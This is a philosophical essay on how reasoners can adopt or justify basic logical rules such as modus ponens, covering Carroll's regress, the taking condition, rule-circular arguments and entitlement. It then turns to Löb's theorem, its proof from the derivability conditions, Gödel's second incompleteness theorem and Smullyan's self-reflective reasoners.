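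People often learn a skill by starting from a description of it. High jumpers learning the Fosbury Flop, in which they go over the bar backwards, follow instructions about the approach, the take-off and the arch of the back, and repeat the jump until it becomes automatic. Harry could try something similar by repeatedly telling himself, "Infer an instance of a general statement you believe." But he would infer instances at random. To infer them only when it was useful, he would need a fuller instruction: if you want to know about a thing, and you believe that it is an F and that all Fs are G, infer that it is G. This instruction is itself general and conditional, and following it seems to take the abilities he lacks. Devitt and Roberts conclude, with some surprise, that Harry cannot train himself.

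Devitt and Roberts think a coach could train Harry. Suppose Harry believes that all the animals in a film talk and that Alex is an animal in the film, and he is wondering about Alex. The coach tells him, "Infer that Alex talks," and he obeys. Since the coach picks the moment, Harry doesn't have to work out when the instruction applies. After many such exercises, he makes such inferences without prompting. Devitt and Roberts count this as rational adoption, since Harry hired the coach because he accepted the principle.

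Birman had excluded training from the start, requiring that acceptance be Harry's "sole reason and explanation" for inferring as he now does. Devitt and Roberts object that nobody could acquire any skill under that condition, not even typing or chess. That seems right, and a good reason not to be alarmed by the adoption problem, but it does not refute Kripke and Birman's claim that accepting a principle is not enough to start using it. Accepting the principle gave Harry a reason to hire the coach, but he got the skill from the exercises, which would presumably have worked on a pupil who had never heard of the principle. Devitt and Roberts also grant that Harry must already make some inferences, because otherwise he wouldn't understand what the coach means by "infer".

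### Following a rule without inferring from it

In *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic* (2024), Paul Boghossian and Crispin Wright question whether Harry has to use the principle as a premise. They describe a tennis player who decides to go to the net after a first serve and stay back after a second. The player can act on this policy throughout a match without repeatedly inferring what it requires. Perhaps Harry could act on the principle about universal statements in the same way.

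If every inference consists in following a rule, then some rules must guide us directly, without our first inferring from them that we may proceed. Otherwise each inference would require another one before it, and no finite thinker could make any. This is Carroll's regress again, in the mind of one reasoner.

Boghossian and Wright find another gap in the argument. Even if applying the principle takes universal instantiation, it doesn't follow that Harry must have this ability before he hears the principle. Hearing it might give him the ability to apply the principle and the ability to draw conclusions about ravens at the same time. But it is hard to say how this would differ from giving Harry a pill that made him perform universal instantiation. Defenders of the adoption problem would not count taking the pill as rational adoption, so they would want to know what the content of the principle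 contributes.

Boghossian and Wright think that Harry faces a different problem. The principle that all universal statements imply their instances contains the word "all", which Harry has to interpret using his own understanding of it. They suppose that he understands the word well enough to look over a tray of biscuits and report that all of them are chocolate fingers, but that nothing in his understanding commits him to drawing conclusions about instances. When he accepts the principle, he takes "all" in this weaker sense, so it gives him no guidance about any particular statement. If his understanding did commit him to instances, he would only be discovering a commitment that he already had.

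This version of the problem does not assume that Harry has to infer from the principle. Boghossian and Wright think it may affect all the usual logical words, since we apparently cannot explain the most basic ones without using them. Whether it affects Carrie is less clear, because her instruction mentions the word "or" inside quotation marks but does not use it. She could follow it even if the word were new to her.

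Lixandru (2025), in *Change of Logic and the Adoption Problem*, draws the more deflationary conclusion that Harry can't learn from a sentence containing "all" because he doesn't understand the word. Children learn numbers by counting, not by studying formal principles, and Lixandru suggests that people can similarly learn "all" through games of seeking and finding. This is a plausible account of how people come to understand the word, but it also supports Kripke's main point, because the practice comes before a statement of the rule.

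### How much Harry needs already

Cohnitz and Nicolai argue that Harry needs less than universal instantiation to apply the principle. He only has to put particular expressions into a pattern, a skill they call schematic substitution. Someone who understands "Sam kisses Martin" can also understand "Martin kisses Sam", which requires breaking sentences into parts and recombining them. So if Harry speaks a language, he can already get from "if all Fs are G, then this F is G" to the case of ravens, and he can then draw the conclusion by modus ponens. They conclude that a reasoner with these two basic skills can adopt other rules, though they concede that nobody could adopt modus ponens from scratch.

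Fiore replies that substituting into a pattern is itself a restricted form of universal instantiation. Anyone who does it has already made some inferences of that kind, and so cannot adopt the rule as Birman defines adoption. But Fiore thinks this definition is too strict if we want to know whether people can change how they reason. Barry, for example, instantiates general statements about statements but suspends judgement when a general statement is about anything else. He can apply the principle that universal statements imply their instances, because it is about statements. He infers that "all ravens are black" implies its instances, and for the first time he concludes that this raven is black. Fiore calls this weak adoption, and it improves Barry's reasoning.

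The disagreement is therefore largely about what should count as adopting a rule. Barry's case shows that a reasoner can extend a rule to a new subject by accepting a statement of it. Neither Barry's case nor schematic substitution helps someone who cannot apply general statements at all.

Finn accepts that nobody can adopt the self-governing rules, and adds that this is true whether we regard logical laws as conventions or as hypotheses, because someone who accepts a law either way still has to apply it. However, the argument is a weaker objection to Quine than Kripke suggested. As Boghossian and Wright observe, Quine can say that we were born with the habit of instantiating, or picked it up from other people, and that the success of science now supports it. He does not have to say that anyone adopted it. The argument challenges only his further claim that we could replace any logical law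 with a new one and then reason by it.

### Yudkowsky's version for machines

None of these replies shows how a statement alone could give Harry his whole ability to infer. The coach needs a pupil who already makes some inferences, and Cohnitz and Nicolai assume a speaker who can handle patterns and use modus ponens. Humans acquire such abilities through evolution and upbringing, but the designer of a machine has to build them in. Yudkowsky discussed this in his 2008 essay *Created Already In Motion*, which starts from Carroll's dialogue.

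Yudkowsky calls the missing ingredient a dynamic, meaning something that happens inside a cognitive system rather than data the system stores. To reason by modus ponens, a mind needs a process that adds Y to its beliefs when it already believes X and "X implies Y". A rock has no such process. Even if we could add X, "X implies Y" and "if X and 'X implies Y', then Y" to the rock, and kept adding longer hypotheticals forever, we would never get Y.

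A simple program shows the difference. Suppose its memory contains "it is night" and "if it is night, it is dark", and a loop searches the memory for pairs of this form and adds the second half of the conditional. When we run the program, the loop adds "it is dark" to the memory. If we replace the loop with a stored sentence describing what it does before running the program, the memory contains three sentences, and "it is dark" is never added.

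Yudkowsky makes the same point about action, using the invented word "fuzzle". Suppose a mind believes that if a toddler is on the train tracks, then pulling the toddler off is fuzzle. It also believes that a toddler is on the tracks. It concludes by modus ponens that pulling the toddler off is fuzzle. It still does nothing unless it has another dynamic, which sends whatever it believes to be fuzzle to the system that controls its movements. Believing that it is fuzzle to send such plans to that system does not help. Proving that minds with this dynamic are more fuzzle than minds without it helps only if the mind already has a dynamic that replaces its own program with one it believes to be more fuzzle.

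A commenter who signed as Ari objected that the Tortoise could repeat its trick. A mind might contain both the belief that X is fuzzle and the dynamic for acting on such beliefs, and still not send X to the action system. It would seem to need a second dynamic to run the first, a third to run the second, and so on. Yudkowsky answered that "dynamics don't say things; they do things."

This is a good answer. Ari's second dynamic starts from the fact that there is a dynamic "saying" what to do, which treats the first dynamic as a stored instruction that something else must carry out. Once the computer is running the program, the loop needs nothing else to carry it out. If we stop the computer, the loop does nothing, but we can fix that by switching the computer on, without adding another sentence.

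Ari also pointed out that some computers can program themselves and others cannot, and that no amount of programming turns the second kind into the first. A general-purpose computer can acquire a new way of adding numbers from a stored program because its hardware can already carry out stored instructions. Similarly, Carrie can adopt a rule about "or" from a statement because she already applies general statements and uses modus ponens.

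Another commenter objected that having to start somewhere does not mean we started in the right place. Yudkowsky's argument leaves this open. A machine with a loop that added P whenever its memory contained Q and "if P then Q" would also have a dynamic, and it could derive many false beliefs from true ones.

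## Relying on a rule without an independent argument for it

A reasoner has to use some rules before it can argue for any, and this is as true of bad rules as of modus ponens. Validity alone can't explain why modus ponens is better. A rule is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, but that is not enough to justify a conclusion drawn with it. Suppose someone learns that x, y, z and n are positive whole numbers and that n is greater than 2, and immediately concludes that xⁿ + yⁿ is not equal to zⁿ. This step never leads from truth to falsehood, by Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. But someone who takes the step without knowing the theorem isn't justified in believing the conclusion. Paul Boghossian gives this example in *Blind Reasoning* (2003), an exchange with Timothy Williamson.

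This person seems to lack any appreciation that the conclusion follows. It is hard to say what that appreciation is without starting Carroll's regress again.

### The taking condition

In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) starts from an everyday case. I wake up and remember that it rained last night. I know that if it rained last night, the streets are wet, so I conclude that they are. For this to be an inference, the first two beliefs must do more than cause the third. A depressive's thought "I am having so much fun" may regularly cause the thought that there is so much suffering in the world, but the depressive does not infer the second from the first.

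Boghossian adapts a remark by the logician Gottlob Frege to say what is missing. Under his taking condition, anyone who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and must draw the conclusion "because of that fact".

The condition explains why a mathematician should worry on learning that a step is not deductively valid, while a scientist who meant only that the evidence made the conclusion probable need not. The two took their premises to support their conclusions in different ways. The condition also explains why hardly anyone could infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic, even recklessly, since without a proof we can't take the axioms to support it.

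The natural suggestion is that taking is a kind of belief. Pavese (2021), in *Reasoning and Presuppositions*, lists four assumptions that together produce a regress:

1. Inferring a conclusion from premises requires taking the premises to support it.
2. Inferring is a process that leads from belief in the premises, by way of the taking, to the conclusion.
3. Taking is a belief or something similar, such as a degree of confidence.
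4. The taking works as a further premise.

In the rain example I begin with two premises. By the first and third assumptions, I must also believe that these two support the conclusion, and by the fourth, this belief is another premise. I must then believe that all three premises support the conclusion, which gives me a fourth premise, and so on. Unlike the Tortoise, I am willing to conclude that the streets are wet, but I would need infinitely many beliefs before I could. Since people do make inferences, at least one of the assumptions must be false.

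### Dropping the condition

Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, rejects the first assumption. Suppose that every inference is controlled by a mental state that registers that the premises support the conclusion. If the state is general, registering that all steps of some kind are permissible, the thinker needs another inference to work out that the present step is of that kind. If the state concerns only the present step, the thinker must have come to be in it somehow. Because people can make endlessly many new inferences, they would apparently have to derive each specific state from general information, which also takes an inference. At some point, then, a mind has to move from one state to another without first registering that the move is in order. Wright sees no reason why inference itself should not be a move of this kind.

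Wright proposes instead that a thinker infers a conclusion from premises by accepting the premises and moving to accept the conclusion for the reason that they accept those premises. Someone who wants a beer and believes there is some in the fridge goes to the kitchen for those reasons, and need not judge that they are good reasons. A smart dog can act for reasons without having the concept of a reason. Pavese lists Sinan Dogramaci and Luis Rosa as others who let inference be blind in this sense. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, agrees that we can understand inference without the condition, and adds that the condition cannot explain all the knowledge we ordinarily gain by inference. Boghossian himself later granted that quick inferences like the one about rain seem to involve no taking state.

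Ulf Hlobil's *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) raises a difficulty for this view. It would be absurd to say, "It rained, therefore the streets are wet, but that is a bad inference." The absurdity resembles that of G. E. Moore's example "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", and Hlobil argues that a theory of inference has to explain it. If inferring includes taking the premises to support the conclusion, the explanation is easy, because the speaker goes on to deny that they do. If inferring is only moving to a conclusion for a reason, it is less clear why the speaker could not think the move a bad one. Wright also doesn't analyze what it is to accept something for a reason, so we still need to know what distinguishes the inference about rain from the depressive's train of thought.

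### Taking without a further premise

Boghossian keeps the condition and suggests that we satisfy it by following a rule. But following a rule seems to require inference. To follow the rule "answer every email immediately", I have to note that an email has arrived and conclude that I must answer it now. He ends by treating rule-following as something we cannot analyse. This stops the regress but does not explain how a rule guides us.

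Valaris, in *Reasoning and Regress*, rejects the second assumption, that inference is a process with the taking as one of its stages. Suppose Fred, a detective, finds a bloody knife in the garden. Once he believes this implies that the butler committed the murder, he already believes that the butler did it, unless he is inattentive or irrational, so there is no gap for another premise to fill. Valaris points out that we understand someone who says that a cake is delicious but that they don't want any. It is much harder to understand someone who says that there is a knife in the garden, and that the butler's guilt follows from this, but that they don't believe he is guilty.

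Fred presumably reached his belief about what follows from the knife by further reasoning, but such reasoning must stop somewhere, as it does in cases like Mary's. She believes that a snake is an asp and that if it is an asp it is venomous, and she concludes that it is venomous. According to Valaris, because she has reasoned her way to this conclusion, she believes that it follows. She is aware of her reasons, and she could not regard them as her reasons without regarding them as good ones.

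Valaris's account avoids the regress, but it has Mary take the premises to support the conclusion because she has drawn it, which is the reverse of what Boghossian required. On this account, she reached the conclusion through a largely unconscious capacity to reason by modus ponens, and those who allow inference to be blind can accept that.

In *Inference as Consciousness of Necessity*, Marcus treats taking the premises to support the conclusion as part of understanding the premises. Anyone who understands "it is raining and it is not raining" knows that it is false and so can't believe it. People can hold contradictory beliefs, but only if they don't have both in mind together. For example, a distracted professor learns that school is cancelled and fumes about losing a day's writing, but goes on packing the children's lunches. Marcus argues that, in the same way, anyone who understands "if"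 already knows that when a conditional and its first half are true, so is its second half. Someone who has both premises in mind together therefore has to accept the conclusion, and no extra premise is needed.

Barry Stroud had rejected this strategy, arguing that having a concept never requires any specific belief. The logician Vann McGee is a possible example. In 1985 he published what he took to be a counterexample to modus ponens. Before the 1980 US presidential election, polls put Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. There was good reason to believe the premises that a Republican would win and that, if a Republican won, then if it was not Reagan it would be Anderson. But there was no good reason to believe the conclusion that if Reagan did not win, Anderson would. Whether or not the counterexample succeeds,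 McGee plainly understood the word "if". Marcus would have to say that McGee knew modus ponens was valid while arguing that it wasn't.

Pavese rejects the fourth assumption, that the taking works as a premise. She compares premises to a ball that somebody puts into a dispenser, and the taking to the slope of the machine. Both the ball and the slope help to explain how fast the ball rolls out, but only the ball is an input.

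The word "therefore" provides some evidence for this view. Someone who says, "Mary is English; therefore, she is brave," presupposes that Mary's being brave follows from her being English, but does not offer this as a premise. The Tortoise turns such a presupposition into a premise by challenging it, but the longer argument has a new presupposition, which he can challenge in turn. Frege wanted mathematicians to declare every proposition they use without proof. If Pavese is right, nobody can do this completely, because all reasoning takes something for granted.

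The dispenser is a good counterexample to the idea that everything a result depends on must be an input. But the slope affects the ball whether or not anything represents it. Pavese's taking is an attitude that can be true or false, and justified or unjustified, so we can ask what justifies it. Pavese distinguishes this question from the regress and notes that philosophers have answered it in several ways.

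### Justification within the reasoner's reach

Internalists about justification hold that a reasoner must be able to know, by reflection alone, that the premises are a good reason for the conclusion. Laurence BonJour's example of Norman makes this view attractive. Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence for or against the claim that he has this power. One day he comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. Most people judge that Norman's belief is not justified, even though his method is reliable.

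BonJour thinks we can simply see that a conclusion must be true if its premises are. In *Blind Reasoning*, Boghossian objects that nobody has explained what this seeing is, and that it would not help anyway. Suppose I believe that today is the 20th and that if today is the 20th, Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall, and I have also seen that every inference by modus ponens is valid. Boghossian points out that I need modus ponens to apply this insight to the concert, just as I needed it to apply Quine's conventions, so I must already be justified in using the rule.

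Wright suggested a possible solution for the internalist, without endorsing it. Seeing that a conclusion follows might directly justify us in accepting it, just as seeing the sky justifies us in believing that it is blue. Boghossian replied that the gap between "if these premises are true, the conclusion must be true" and "I am justified in believing the conclusion" is too wide for direct justification. Dark clouds justify a belief that it will rain, but only through an inference. This reply is less convincing than the rest of his argument, because I wanted to justify a belief about a concert, not a belief about my own justification.

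Besson (2021), in *Carroll's Regress, Guidance and Explicit Representation*, argues more generally that internalist accounts are not open to Carroll-style regresses and that the usual externalist alternatives are inadequate. To defend this view, an internalist has to explain how a justification available to me supports my inference without becoming one of its premises. Wright's comparison with sight describes what such an account would look like, but doesn't show how it works.

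### Arguing for modus ponens by modus ponens

Perhaps we can argue for a rule with a rule-circular argument, which is one that uses the rule in at least one of its steps. This differs from assuming the conclusion, since an argument for modus ponens can use the rule without having "modus ponens is valid" as a premise.

The usual argument for modus ponens relies on the truth table for "if P then Q", which makes the conditional false only when P is true and Q is false. The left-hand column below uses this table to show that modus ponens never leads from truths to a falsehood. The right-hand column applies the same method to affirming the consequent, the invalid rule that infers P from "if P then Q" and Q.

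| | Argument for modus ponens | Argument for affirming the consequent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suppose that P is true and "if P then Q" is true. | Suppose that Q is true and "if P then Q" is true. |
| 2 | If "if P then Q" is true, then if P is true, Q is true. (Truth table) | If Q is true if P is true, then "if P then Q" is true. (Truth table) |
| 3 | If P is true, Q is true. (**Modus ponens** on 1 and 2) | If P is true, Q is true. (**Affirming the consequent** on 1 and 2) |
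| 4 | Q is true. (**Modus ponens** on 1 and 3) | P is true. (**Affirming the consequent** on 1 and 3) |

Both arguments start from correct statements about the truth table, and each uses only the rule it defends. We know the right-hand conclusion is false from cases such as the number 6, which is even but not divisible by 4. But someone who reasoned by affirming the consequent would find the right-hand argument as good as we find the left-hand one.

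An even worse pair of rules has a shorter defense. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior invented a connective, "tonk", with two rules. From A, we may infer "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B", we may infer B. Together, these rules let us infer any statement from any other. A user of tonk could start from "0 = 0", infer "0 = 0 tonk the tonk rules never lead to falsehood", and then conclude that the tonk rules never lead to falsehood. The user could conclude just as quickly that they sometimes do.

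Haack (1976) argued in *The Justification of Deduction* that deduction therefore faces problems like those Hume found in induction, although both sides in the dispute about induction tended to assume that deduction was safe. A rule-circular argument has some value because it can expose a bad rule. If my rule is to believe everything in my almanac, and I read in it that the almanac is unreliable, I have learned that there is a problem with the rule. But passing such a test gives little reason to trust a rule, since affirming the consequent and tonk can pass it too. People who lacked the left-hand argument had not met the demand for one, but supplying it would not improve their reasoning, since they could follow it only if they already used modus ponens.

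### Dummett on explanation and persuasion

Michael Dummett, in a 1973 paper that shares its title with Haack's, held that whether circularity is a fault depends on what the argument is for. To persuade someone, an argument needs premises and steps that they can accept without already accepting the conclusion. In an explanation, everyone already accepts the fact being explained. Suppose the kitchen is flooded, and a plumber explains that a pipe froze and burst. The flood may be our only evidence that the pipe froze, but this does not spoil the explanation. In the same way, the truth-table argument could not persuade someone who doubted modus ponens, but it might explain to the rest of us why the rule works.

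Dummett also wanted to explain deduction in general. In *To Explain Deduction* (2017), Dag Prawitz describes the task at the deepest level as saying how deduction can be legitimate and still give us new knowledge. If the premises already guarantee the conclusion, it is hard to see how drawing it could teach us anything, yet people do learn from proofs.

This distinction shows that using modus ponens in an account of modus ponens need not be a mistake, but it does not separate good rules from bad ones. Someone who used affirming the consequent as a rule could offer the right-hand column as an explanation of why it works. We would reply that there is nothing to explain, because the rule doesn't work. An explanation of modus ponens likewise assumes that modus ponens works, so we need some right to rely on the rule before we explain it.

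### Entitlement to basic rules

That right might be an entitlement, which is a warrant to rely on something without needing any argument or evidence for it. In *Warrant for Nothing*, Wright (2004) argues that some warrants cannot come from evidence, though he admits the argument is debatable. Suppose I pinch myself to find out whether I am dreaming. The result can support "I am not dreaming" only as strongly as I am already warranted in thinking that I really pinched myself rather than dreamed it. So no such test could give me my first warrant for believing that I am awake. Arguments for modus ponens seem to have the same problem, because they can give me a warrant only if I am already warranted in using the rule.

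If we may rely on some things without evidence, we need to know why we may not rely on the rules for tonk. Boghossian answered in 2003 that some inferences are blind but blameless. If thinkers cannot have the concept "if" without being willing to reason by modus ponens, they can hardly be at fault for reasoning that way before they find a justification. Until they reason that way, they cannot even consider whether a conditional is true.

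As stated, this principle permits too many rules. Boghossian thinks nobody could follow the rules for tonk, since someone prepared to infer anything from anything would no longer be inferring. But he invents a word that someone could use, "flurg", with the rules that every elliptical equation is flurg and that anything flurg corresponds to a modular form. Together these rules yield the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture, which Wiles needed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and inventing a word cannot entitle anyone to such a deep theorem.

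To fix this, Boghossian disqualifies concepts that build in a claim when they could have left it open. Physicists can ask whether there are any neutrinos because having the concept commits them only to a conditional, roughly that if anything fits the theory, neutrinos do. "Flurg" could also have had a conditional version, so the unconditional one is defective. The concept "if" has no conditional version, because we would need "if" to state it. We therefore cannot be blamed for using it as it is.

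Williamson, in the second half of *Blind Reasoning*, challenges the account's premise about what it takes to possess a concept, and McGee's case suggests a reason to doubt that premise. Schechter and Enoch, in *Meaning and Justification*, argue that facts about meaning cannot be the fundamental source of our justification for using modus ponens. By 2012 Boghossian had come to think that the taking condition threatened the account, because if we reason with the contents of our thoughts, those contents must explain how we infer and cannot come from the inferences.

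A reasoner can also be blameless and still be wrong. Boghossian deliberately left open whether an inference must be valid to justify its conclusion. If a creature's only way of thinking about conditionals included a bad rule, we could excuse it for using the rule, but the excuse would not make its conclusions more likely to be true. BonJour made a similar complaint about Strawson's defence of induction. Entitlement explains how a reasoner can begin without an argument, but the reasoner still has to find out whether the starting point was good.

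### Examining a mind with the same mind

In his 2008 essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky asks why he should trust his own brain or Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest theory that fits the facts. He treats these as ordinary questions. His brain evolved on the savanna and not for mathematics, which gives him specific grounds for doubt, but natural selection would have eliminated brains that were completely unsuited to reasoning. He uses his brain to reach this verdict and sees no alternative, since he would have to use it even to decide to trust a computer instead. He concedes that a listener who did not already use modus ponens "might be out of luck".

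Yudkowsky contrasts this kind of examination with a sheet of paper on which someone has written that the whole sheet is true and that a helium atom weighs 20 grams. The statements support each other, but we have no plausible story of how anyone could have learned the mass of helium by writing them down. We do have such a story for the brain. We also can't discover from the sheet that it is wrong, whereas people who examine their own minds sometimes find faults. His example is religious people who lose their faith after noticing, while they still believe, that their prayers go unanswered. They don't first empty their minds of religion and then consider it neutrally.

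This does not answer Hume, because minds with the opposite rule could endorse it on reflection just as we endorse induction. Yudkowsky imagines minds that expect the future to differ from the past, and that defend this habit by saying, "Because it's never worked for us before!" He replies that natural selection produced our minds, whereas a mind put together at random might well settle into a coherent set of errors. This gives us a reason to trust our own minds, but it relies on evidence about the past that the other minds would read differently. He accepts that the justification is a loop, but denies that this exempts any part of it from criticism.

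This is sound as advice, and it works best when one part of a mind can check another. I can test my memory against a diary, or my arithmetic against a calculator. Modus ponens is harder to examine because I use it to interpret the test results. If I applied the rule wrongly, the same error could affect how I read the results, and I might never find it.

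## Löb's theorem: what a theory cannot prove about its own proofs

Someone who checks modus ponens by using modus ponens may never notice an error. For a formal theory such as PA, we can work out exactly how much of its own soundness it can prove. PA's soundness schema consists of the sentences □φ → φ ("if PA proves φ, then φ"), which are all true if PA is sound. Löb's theorem implies that PA proves such a sentence only when it also proves φ.

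### Henkin's question

Gödel's coding allows a sentence of arithmetic to refer to itself. For any property of sentences that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence A such that PA proves "A if and only if the sentence A has the property". Gödel chose unprovability and obtained a sentence G for which PA proves "G if and only if not □G". If PA is consistent, it does not prove G, so G is true.

Leon Henkin, an American logician, asked what happens if we choose provability instead. This gives a sentence H for which PA proves "H if and only if □H". If PA proves H, then H is true, and if it doesn't, H is false. Neither case leads to an obvious contradiction, so it is hard to guess whether PA proves H.

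As Graham Priest recounts in the magazine Inference (2021), Löb answered the question by proving something more general. Let T be PA or any other theory that meets the conditions below, and let □ stand for provability in T. Then, for any sentence φ:

- If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

Since PA proves □H → H, which is half of the equivalence for H, it also proves H.

Conversely, if T proves φ, it also proves "if X, then φ" for any X, including □φ. So T proves the soundness statement for exactly the sentences it proves.

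### The derivability conditions

Besides self-reference, Löb's proof relies on three facts about □, which logicians call the derivability conditions:

- (D1) If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- (D2) T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- (D3) T proves □φ → □□φ.

D1 holds for PA because checking a proof is a calculation. Any proof of φ has a code number, and PA can prove by calculation that this number codes a proof of φ. D2 holds because we can write a proof of "if φ, then ψ", then a proof of φ, and add ψ as the last line to get a proof of ψ. In effect, D2 states in PA's own language that PA's proofs can use modus ponens. D3 holds because the argument for D1 can be formalized in PA.

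### The proof

The proof adapts Curry's paradox, which appeared earlier in the argument that the moon is made of green cheese. Let L be the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". The same reasoning seems to prove that L is true, and therefore that Santa Claus exists.

The argument moves freely between "L is true" and L. The usual response is that no language can allow this for all its own sentences, and arithmetic has no formula for truth anyway. But it does have one for provability. So let L now be a sentence that T proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then Santa Claus exists". Arithmetic cannot mention Santa Claus, so φ takes his place in the formal proof, and it can be any sentence of arithmetic. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves each of these lines:

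| | Line | In words | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □φ → φ | If "Santa exists" is provable, Santa exists. | Assumption of the theorem |
| 2 | L ↔ (□L → φ) | L holds if and only if, if L is provable, Santa exists. | Self-reference |
| 3 | L → (□L → φ) | If L holds, then if L is provable, Santa exists. | Half of 2 |
| 4 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | Line 3 is provable. | D1 on 3 |
| 5 | □L → □(□L → φ) | If L is provable, so is "if L is provable, Santa exists". | D2 on 4 |
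| 6 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | If L is provable, then if "L is provable" is provable too, so is "Santa exists". | D2 on 5 |
| 7 | □L → □□L | If L is provable, "L is provable" is provable. | D3 |
| 8 | □L → □φ | If L is provable, "Santa exists" is provable. | 6 and 7 |
| 9 | □L → φ | If L is provable, Santa exists. | 8 and 1 |
| 10 | L | L holds. | 9 and 2 |
| 11 | □L | L is provable. | D1 on 10 |
| 12 | φ | Santa exists. | Modus ponens on 9 and 11 |

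The proof uses the assumption only once, to get from line 8 to line 9. Without it, T can still prove that if L is provable, so is "Santa exists", but it cannot prove that Santa exists. This is why Curry's argument would prove every sentence, while Löb's proves only those for which T already proves the soundness statement.

Löb's theorem says that if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ. It is easy to misread this as saying that □φ → φ implies φ. Yudkowsky turned this mistake into a puzzle in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* (2008). The mistaken argument is that, by Löb's theorem and the deduction theorem, PA proves (□φ → φ) → φ. If φ is 0 = 1, that sentence is equivalent to □(0 = 1), so PA would prove its own inconsistency.

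IssaRice's wiki page *Eliezer Yudkowsky's Löb's theorem puzzle* explains that the deduction theorem does not apply, because it needs a derivation of φ from the assumption □φ → φ, whereas Löb's theorem requires that PA prove □φ → φ. If line 1 were only an assumption, line 10 would show that L follows from PA together with that assumption. We could not then use D1 to reach line 11, because □L concerns proofs from PA alone. PA does prove □(□φ → φ) → □φ, which is Löb's theorem stated in PA's own language. According to nLab's *Löb's theorem*, provability logic, the modal logic of □, takes this formula as an axiom.

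### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

Let φ be 0 = 1. PA proves that 0 is not 1, so in PA the sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to "not □(0 = 1)", which expresses PA's consistency. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves this sentence, it also proves 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Gödel had reached this result in 1931 through G, and the logic text *The Unprovability of Consistency* sets out his argument. The argument that a consistent PA does not prove G is simple enough to carry out inside PA, so PA proves "if PA is consistent, then G is not provable". If PA also proved its own consistency, it would prove that G is not provable. That statement is equivalent to G, so PA would prove G, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

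### What the theorem blocks

Under Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if PA proves P, then P" only when it can prove P itself. For example, PA proves that 2 + 2 = 4, that this sentence is provable, and that if it is provable then 2 + 2 = 4. A mathematician working on a conjecture can't make the problem easier by first proving, within PA, that the conjecture is true if PA proves it. Löb's theorem would turn a proof of that statement into a proof of the conjecture, so the first step is as hard as proving the conjecture.

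The theorem also gives us no reason to think that any of PA's proofs are bad. If PA is sound, it never proves "□φ, but not φ". When it doesn't prove φ, it leaves "if □φ, then φ" undecided, and a stronger theory can settle it.

PA can even prove that any particular proof is reliable. For a given number n, it proves "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ", even when φ is 0 = 1. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, credits Gödel with noticing this. If n does code a proof of φ, then PA proves φ, and so proves the conditional. If n does not, PA can establish this by calculation, and the conditional follows because its first half is false. So PA proves the conditional for each number separately. But when PA does not prove φ, it cannot prove the general statement that if any number codes a proof of φ, then φ.

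By Löb's theorem, a theory that proved its whole soundness schema would prove every sentence. Whittle's *Proving Unprovability* (2017) gives a shorter argument that such a theory is inconsistent. The schema includes □G → G, where G is equivalent to "not □G". The theory would therefore prove that if □G, then not □G, and so it would prove "not □G". It would then prove G, and by D1 it would also prove □G, which is a contradiction. This argument uses self-reference, ordinary logic and D1, but not D2 or D3, so a theory that escapes Gödel's theorem by giving up D2 or D3 still cannot prove its own soundness schema.

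### Reasoners who believe in their own consistency

Raymond Smullyan restated these results in terms of belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) quotes his paper *Logicians Who Reason About Themselves* (1986) on the "complete parallelism" between logicians who believe propositions and systems that prove them. His puzzle book *Forever Undecided* explains this parallelism through an island where every inhabitant is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones.

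The reasoner who visits the island believes every tautology, and if she believes p and "if p, then q", she sooner or later believes q. She knows that her beliefs work this way, which corresponds to D2. Whenever she believes something, she believes that she believes it, as in D1, and she knows this about herself, as in D3. Smullyan calls her a reasoner of type 4. She believes the rules of the island, and she also believes that she is consistent.

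An islander tells her, "You will never believe that I am a knight." She reasons as follows:

1. Suppose I come to believe that he is a knight.
2. Then I will believe what he said, namely that I never believe he is a knight.
3. I will also believe that I do believe he is a knight, because I am always aware of my beliefs.
4. So I will be inconsistent.
5. But I am consistent, so I will never believe that he is a knight.
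6. That is what he said, so he is a knight.

She now believes that he is a knight, and so believes that she believes it. This second belief contradicts her conclusion in step 5 that she would never believe he is a knight, so her belief in her own consistency has made her inconsistent.

If she had held no opinion about her own consistency, she would have stopped at step 4, knowing only that she would be inconsistent if she ever believed the islander was a knight. She could then have stayed consistent. In that case, if the rules of the island held, he would have been a knight and she would never have found out. The statement that he is a knight corresponds to G, which is true but not provable in PA.

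A reasoner who believes that all her beliefs are true, whom Smullyan calls conceited, gets into trouble more easily. She needs only tautologies and modus ponens. She argues that if the islander were a knave, his statement would be false, so she would come to believe that he was a knight. Since she believes she is never wrong, she infers that he would then be a knight. This contradicts the assumption that he is a knave, so she concludes that he is a knight. Her belief makes his statement false, so if the rules of the island hold, he is a knave.

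The reasoner can protect herself by refusing to believe the rules of the island. *Forever Undecided* points out that mathematical systems do not have this option. PA itself proves that G is equivalent to "not □G", so the equivalence does not rest on an assumption like the island's rules.

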